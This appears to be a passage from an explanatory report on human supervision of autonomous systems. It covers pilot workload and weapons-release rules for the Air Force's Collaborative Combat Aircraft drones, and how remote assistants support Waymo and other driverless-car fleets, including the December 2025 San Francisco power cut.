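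A busy pilot could also hand the drones to someone else. Trevithick reports that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during a mission. Air Force Materiel Command tested portable ground stations for CCA in Ohio in August 2026, with prototypes from five vendors. A handover takes little effort if both people know when it has happened, but otherwise each may assume the other is watching, and the drones could go unsupervised when the pilot most needs help.

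### Cropsey's warning

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that the service could "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. Speaking earlier about operators in general, he said mental workload was "literally overwhelming" them. He thinks the person making lethal decisions needs a "largely intuitive" choice, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use.

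Cropsey's warning is an expert's judgement rather than a test result, since Trevithick quotes no measurements to support it. It still carries some weight, because officials responsible for buying an aircraft usually have little reason to volunteer doubts about it. The warning also fits the earlier experiments, in which people supervising several simulated vehicles often failed to notice that one needed attention, even though they had no aircraft of their own to fly.

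The phone is a less convincing model for decisions about weapons. Phone users can ignore the machinery because it nearly always works and mistakes do little harm. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a simple display, and its symbol wrongly identified the aircraft as a missile. A pilot needs a quick way to see the software's level of confidence and which sensor supplied the information. A single mark beside the target, with more detail on request, could show this without adding much to the workload.

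### Three drones or eight?

Trevithick writes that it is "not entirely clear" how many CCA the Air Force expects one person to manage, and notes that people have proposed ratios from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. These ratios may describe how many drones fly with each fighter rather than how many one pilot directs. For example, if four fighters fly with 12 drones, the ratio is 3:1 whether each pilot directs three drones or one pilot directs all 12 while the others fight.

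The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of how long each drone would have to manage alone at each ratio. The table assumes that each decision about a drone takes 20 seconds, as in the first section's example, and that the pilot can give only part of their time to the drones.

| Share of time for drones | Time alone, 3 drones | Time alone, 8 drones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a ground operator) | 40 s | 2 min 20 s |
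| 20% | 4 min 40 s | 13 min |
| 5% | 19 min 40 s | 53 min |

Thirteen minutes alone is easy on a quiet patrol and very demanding in air combat.

In search operations, the number of drones one person can fly also depends on the task. An operator landing a drone with a joystick can handle only that one, while an operator managing patrols in fixed areas can potentially handle hundreds. One order can also cover several drones, so a ratio of drones to pilots means little without knowing the task, the kind of order and how much time the pilot can spare for it.

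The public evidence from flight supports neither ratio. The F-22 pilot in October directed one drone, and the MQ-20 demonstrations used one each. Laboratory results are slightly more encouraging for three drones than for eight. Flexible control helped RoboFlag players with four robots but not with eight, and FleetScape's pilots lost track of their drones' status somewhere between five and ten. But all of those people sat at a control station and had no aircraft of their own to fly. STAR-SKY participants flew a simulated fighter but had no drones to direct. A useful experiment would have pilots fly the same simulated battle with no drones, then with one, three and eight. It should measure both how well they fly their own aircraft and what the drones achieve, since a pilot could manage eight drones well while flying into danger.

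### Who decides to fire

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a simulated target. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will not use weapons autonomously, and a human operator will decide whether to release them. In the same statement, Gen. Dale White says the tests support the idea that CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

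The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks a target and orders the attack, and the software then handles the approach and timing. They are harder to reconcile if the pilot can authorise attacks on any aircraft of a certain type within a certain area for the next 20 minutes, because the pilot would then be deciding without knowing which aircraft the missile would hit. The Air Force's statement does not specify how broad the parameters can be.

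DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, distinguishes between these cases. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. (News reports also call CCA "semi-autonomous", but usually because the aircraft mostly fly themselves.) Under the directive, the first kind of order above would be semi-autonomous, and the second would probably be autonomous.

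The directive sets several requirements that affect a cockpit interface:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Trained operators must find the interface easy to understand. It has to show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- An attack must stay within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, the system has to stop or ask for further instructions.
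- A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets by itself if it loses its link.
- Training and doctrine must help operators understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do.

The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include some supervised defences against saturation attacks. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it does not define "appropriate" by a number of seconds or a step on the ten-level scale.

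The Air Force's promise about CCA is therefore stricter than the directive. A future programme could drop the promise and still comply with the directive, if the senior officials agreed. Part of the promise, that the operator keeps command and control of the drone "at all times", can't be literally true, because nobody can command a drone whose link has failed. The operator can keep control over the limits they set beforehand, so the display of those limits is very important. A pilot with three drones has to know which of them has permission to fire, at what, and when the permission expires.

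### How the Air Force is testing it

According to D'Urso, Anduril tested the connection on the ground before any fighter pilot directed a CCA in flight. In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the drone's software against a simulated aircraft. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they add the real electronics. Both can show whether the software receives and executes an order, but they reveal little about pilot overload because neither requires a tired pilot responding to a missile warning. Cropsey also wants the Air Force to make its mistakes in virtual trials before it risks lives. Simulators are probably the only practical way to put many pilots through the same ambush with different numbers of drones.

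The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, set up in 2024, gives CCA to ordinary operators early in development. Its job is to write a "playbook" of tactics and procedures for people using the drones, which is different from the planning software of the same name. In the April exercise, the unit's own members ran every sortie from a simulated forward base, and Anduril said they needed only a handful of maintainers with a few days' training. The exercise was a better test of everyday use than a flight by the manufacturer's staff.

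The sorties still tested ground control and logistics more than cockpit control. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says they refined procedures but gives no figures for workload, situation awareness or operator errors. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters, argues in the same release that an "85% solution" today is far better than a perfect one that never arrives. That is reasonable if the missing 15% is range or payload, but waiting might be wiser if it is the part of the display that shows a pilot which drone can fire.

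Recent trials have used more drones. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, reports that several Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) flew in formation on 26 October 2026 using Shield AI's Hivemind software. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that they also practised tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Software that keeps drones in formation should reduce the pilot's work, because one order can then move the group. But the pilot must still be able to split the group and tell which drone has a problem.

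A YFQ-42A has since fired an AIM-120 too, in a test leading up to a validation event in December, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Around the start of December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters, according to Trevithick and Altman's *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (2026). Flying four drones among many crewed aircraft should cause confusion that a planned demonstration avoids. The Air Force had published no results by 5 December.

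The Pentagon also has formal rules for such tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including after significant changes to their software. DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of systems that use AI or autonomy. In operational tests, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing covers more than firing a missile, since it examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are.

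The directive sets no maximum workload and no maximum number of drones per pilot. Its interface requirements are specific enough to suggest what testers should measure, though:

| Requirement | A test with pilots | A result that should worry designers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for trained operators to understand | Stop the simulation and ask what each drone will do next | Pilots answer confidently but wrongly |
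| Shows the system's status | Cut one drone's link without warning and time the response | Pilots keep sending orders to that drone |
| Clear ways to switch functions on and off | Withdraw permission to fire in the middle of an attack | Pilots cancel it for the wrong drone, or too late |

Workload ratings would also be useful. The public accounts of the April exercise and the October flight include none of these measures. The Air Force may have good reasons to keep some of them secret, since an enemy would want to know when pilots become overloaded, but it could still publish the method and the number of pilots.

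### A manual for judging surprises

Search argues that the Air Force also lacks guidance for pilots on what to do when a drone behaves unexpectedly. Aircraft manuals contain checklists for normal flight and emergencies, and treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. Search has reviewed the three volumes of operating manuals that Air Combat Command has drafted for CCA, and says that no existing guidance teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent (the software that decides how to carry out the pilot's order) is "smart or broken". In Search's view, existing manuals and directives prepare people to do little more than approve or veto actions that follow from pre-programmed rules.

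The first live flight of the CCA programme's shared autonomy software shows the problem. The agent had to hold a height and speed inside an area on the map and work out which way to turn to stay there, but it made an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout the flight, but pilots will not have one on call in combat.

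Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft with the same control software. It would have three main features:

1. **Difficulty for the agent.** The manual would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, not for a person. If one corner of a patrol area closes, a human pilot barely notices, but an agent might start cutting across the area instead of following its edge.
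2. **Probabilities.** Simulators would show how reliably the agent does each task under different conditions. Operators would compare the day's conditions with those in which the agent trained.
3. **The operator's attention.** The manual would rate a task as riskier if the agent needs orders more often than the operator can give them.

Search rejects three alternatives to a shared manual. Senior leaders could tell units how to use the drones, but Search argues that the people who fight should decide what is valuable. Aircraft manuals could tell pilots to expect the unexpected, which is too vague to help. The Pentagon could amend Directive 3000.09, but it is too general for rules about a particular boundary or sensor. A shared manual could also spread lessons from one type of drone to the rest without requiring changes to each aircraft's own manual.

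The case for tolerating surprises is that the Air Force is paying partly for them. If pilots override everything they didn't expect, Search writes, the service might as well buy remote-controlled drones or missiles. This argument is persuasive for a drone far from anyone else, but weaker near friendly aircraft, whose pilots need to predict what the drone will do, even if its choice is clever. Search overrode the agent in the test flight largely for that reason.

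A pilot deciding whether to let a drone's surprising move continue should consider how bad a collision would be as well as how likely it is. If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of a clever manoeuvre, the pilot should let the move continue only if the chance of a collision is below about one in 1,000. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need roughly 3,000 trials without a collision. They could run these in simulators, but Search warns that sensor data may be better in training than in combat, and that a new software version can introduce a bug however much the agent has trained. After an update, testers would have to repeat the trials, at least for the tasks it affects.

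Pilots also can't work through probabilities during a fight. The manual would have to turn them into simple rules, such as "within five kilometres of a friendly aircraft, override any turn you didn't expect". Outside that distance, the pilot could wait to see what the drone did. The cockpit would need a matching control, like the pre-planned heading that Search used, so that a pilot with one second to act could make the drone predictable without working out what it was trying to do.

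## Remote assistance of driverless cars

Most driverless taxis are supposed to detect for themselves when they need help, whereas a fighter pilot has to notice when a drone needs correcting. The taxi drives itself and requests help from a person in a remote office when it encounters a situation it cannot resolve. By February 2026, Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week in this way, a scale of everyday use that none of the military systems has reached.

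### Driving, assisting and monitoring

People use "remote operation" for three different jobs:

- **Remote driving:** a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance in real time.
- **Remote assistance:** the car does the driving, and a person gives it information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage.
- **Remote monitoring:** a person watches one or more vehicles for trouble without waiting for a request.

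Someone who only answers requests does less than a supervisor in the usual sense, because they neither plan the trip nor monitor it.

It is not always clear from the equipment whether a remote operator is driving a car or advising it. *Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) describes a system from Munich in which the operator clicks six or seven points on a screen and software turns them into a smooth path. The car checks the path, the operator approves it, and the car follows it. The paper classes this as remote driving because the operator is responsible for safety and must watch the car throughout. On a test track, one experienced operator guided a car around a construction site seven times with a steering wheel, then seven times with drawn paths. Both methods worked, at about 4 km/h. The car kept further from obstacles with the drawn paths but took smoother curves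 with the steering wheel.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff cannot drive them. Other companies allow more:

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the car proposes | Michigan |
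| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Monitor the fleet, assess scenes and suggest paths | United States |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driverless taxi turns into a narrow street where a removal van blocks the lane. With an arrangement like Waymo's, this happens:

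1. The car stops, sends video and asks how to get past.
2. Software gives the request to a free assistant who has the right certificate for that kind of question.
3. The car keeps working on the problem. According to Waymo's reply to Senator Markey, its cars settle the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.
4. The assistant sees that the van's crew is unloading and suggests a path through the oncoming lane.
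5. The car compares the path with what its sensors detect now. It can follow the path, wait or refuse. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.
6. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo puts the average time between a car's question and the assistant's answer at "a matter of seconds". Little of that time is spent on transmission. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, so the round trip for an answer from the Philippines takes about a fifth of a second longer than for one from the US. That delay would matter to someone steering remotely, but it makes little difference when the car is stationary and the assistant needs five seconds to look at the street.

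### Advice the car can refuse

This arrangement deliberately limits directability, so the assistant can influence the car but usually cannot compel it. The limit protects passengers when the assistant makes a mistake or sees an outdated picture. Aurora adds that if its own staff can't steer a lorry remotely, an intruder in its network can't either.

The drawback is that the car may wrongly refuse a suggestion, and the assistant must then suggest something else or send somebody to fetch the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports a San Francisco fire official's complaint that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stopped car, which leaves firefighters to do it.

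Waymo has built one exception for cars that stop in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road: a specially trained assistant in the United States can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used this outside training. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, so they can do more to clear a junction, but they are responsible for driving through a camera link.

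The car's ability to reject advice also provides less protection than it seems to. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles because its sensors detect them, but it is much less able to check an answer about what something means. If it cannot tell whether a row of cones closes the road and the assistant wrongly answers "no", it has no better information to justify overruling the answer. All the companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

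### A workstation with seven screens

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a workstation for remote assistance in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023). Three screens at the top show video from the car. Three below show its technical condition, the list of requests and a map. The operator accepts a request from the list, the station suggests a type of action, such as "Give Clearance", and the operator carries it out on a touchscreen at the bottom.

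The participants handled three simulated problems:

- A puddle reflected the surrounding buildings, and the car could not tell whether it was safe to continue. The operator looked at the video and gave clearance.
- A parked vehicle blocked the lane. The operator set waypoints around it through the oncoming lane.
- A road was closed. The operator chose one of several alternative routes.

The analysis covered 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the engineering qualifications that German law required for the role. They handled each problem both on its own and while doing a memory task, which stood in for other work. Every five seconds they heard a digit and said whether it matched the previous one (the easier version) or the one before that (the harder version). The table shows the published results averaged across the three problems.

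| Measure | No memory task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time from acceptance to solution | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Awareness rating (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Workload rating (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |

The memory task raised workload, though never past the middle of the scale, and the harder version significantly lowered awareness. Schrank and colleagues also conclude that more mental load made people slower to solve the problems, but the evidence is mixed because people were slightly faster with the easier memory task than with none. Everyone did the runs without a memory task first, so practice may have offset some of the slowdown.

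Participants gave the station a usability score of 76 out of 100, between "good" and "excellent". However, they had rehearsed all three problems, and the experiment measured how quickly they answered but not whether they answered correctly. The suggested action was also never wrong. The results support the layout for routine requests but provide little evidence about complacency. Schrank and colleagues recommend that someone else handle jobs such as talking to passengers.

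### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo told Senator Markey that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars. That is one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The most senior group, which deals with collisions and the police, works only in the United States.

Waymo has 43 cars per remote assistant, compared with IMPACT's 12 vehicles per operator, but the jobs differ. IMPACT's operator decided where the vehicles should go. Waymo's assistants are not assigned particular cars to monitor, and most cars need no help from them at any given moment.

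Waymo does not disclose the number of requests, but its other figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars use. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is at most 106 seconds for each of 400,000 trips if they never pause. If they are busy no more than 70% of the time, to avoid overload, the limit falls to 74 seconds. The cars therefore do nearly all the driving without help, as Waymo says. There would be little spare time, however, if every car in a city suddenly needed an extra minute of help.

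### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But during the outage they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer, which is a form of management by consent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution early on, when it had fewer cars.

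The timeline below combines Waymo (2026), a filing to the state regulator, with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car out of the way |
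| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly report this as more than 1,500 cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo's count includes stops in ordinary congestion, so not every stop involved a traffic light. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

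The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA cautions that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, but also that many incidents went unreported because staff were busy.

The power cut overloaded the staff who answer Waymo's hotline at the same time as those who answer requests from the cars. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

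### Why staffing for the average fails

If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 20 seconds, answering them all takes 4.4 hours of work every hour. Eight assistants would be busy 56% of the time. They could answer 24 requests a minute and would receive about 13 on average. As long as the cars ask independently, more than 24 requests would arrive in well under 1% of minutes.

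Now the traffic lights fail, and every car asks for confirmation after each five minutes of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 160 requests a minute, but eight assistants can still answer only 24. A queue builds up until most of the fleet is standing in it:

- Each minute, 24 cars get an answer and drive for five minutes, so only 24 × 5 = 120 cars are moving at any time.
- The other 680 are waiting, and each waits 680/24 = 28 minutes.

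Keeping all 800 cars moving would take 54 assistants, even though the assistants work as fast and the cars drive as well as before. The ratio of assistants to cars was safe only while the cars' requests for help were independent of one another.

Waymo can draw on assistants who serve other cities, so it had more spare capacity than this example allows, and its cars stopped on a much smaller scale. But real streets also make a queue worse, because a waiting car blocks traffic and causes new problems for the cars behind it. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who sees one car at a time may free the wrong one first. The assistant would need a map of the whole jam, which is closer to what IMPACT provides than to a list of separate questions.

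Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline largely supports this. The lights had been failing for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost another hour. But the cars are designed to wait at a junction until somebody answers, whereas Aurora's lorries are meant to make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if no answer comes.

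### One instruction for the whole fleet

Extra assistants hired to handle such surges would sit idle on nearly all other days. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there make fewer requests when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about unlit traffic lights. Marking an area resembles what Christopher Miller calls a policy in Playbook, because a person settles a question once for many vehicles instead of answering it hundreds of times.

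The risk is that one mistaken instruction now affects every car in the area. Some junctions may also be too confusing to cross without help, so the cars must still be able to request it.

Zoox describes another approach, in which it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can offer fewer robotaxis when they are overloaded. This lowers demand for remote assistance, but only if the company acts before the cars get stuck. Most reports from San Francisco came after Waymo had suspended its service.

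At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company could add assistants as demand rose, and that their location had made no difference in December. Jain is probably right about location, since an extra fifth of a second is trivial next to a wait of several minutes. The claim about supply is harder to judge because, KQED reports, Waymo could not tell the hearing how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

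An earthquake would be a harder test because it gives no warning. It could also cut the connection between cars and their remote assistants, in which case adding assistants would not help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but hundreds of them would be looking for a space at once, on streets that fire engines may need.

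### When the car does not ask

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure and that another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions.

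If a car misidentifies a closed road as open, nothing prompts it to request help, and Waymo's assistants do not monitor cars that haven't requested it. Remote monitoring could catch some of these mistakes. But people monitor poorly when nothing happens for long periods, and if they take five seconds to react, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. Software that compares a car's route with reported closures seems a better safeguard, provided somebody reports them promptly.

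### Rules for remote staff

California finished new rules for driverless vehicles in spring 2026. According to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, remote drivers need a special permit. Remote assistants need only an ordinary driving licence, although the original proposal would have required a permit for them too. Both must meet training standards. Requiring a permit only for remote drivers makes sense for tasks that depend on reflexes, but an assistant who misjudges a closed road can also cause a crash.

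Two other requirements respond to complaints like San Francisco's. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. When officials declare an emergency zone, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to Automotive Fleet. Neither limit covers how long a car may wait for a remote assistant. In the example above, 680 cars would already be stuck when the order to leave arrived.

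Germany was initially stricter. In 2023, its law allowed remote assistance on public roads but not remote driving. A car's safety could not depend on a quick response from a remote assistant, so the car had to be able to reach a safe state by itself. This requirement works better in a power cut than a staffing ratio does, but a car that stops safely for its passengers can still block an ambulance.

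US Senator Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, the signal delay between them and the car, and reporting. A limit on signal delay is important for remote driving, but it would not have helped in San Francisco, where the delay came from the queue for remote assistance. Regulators would learn more from the longest waits during a surge than from the average wait on a normal day. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test them with city agencies, on the road if necessary. In one such test, the companies and agencies could simulate a district losing all its traffic signals at 5:00 p.m. and count how many cars are still moving at 5:30.
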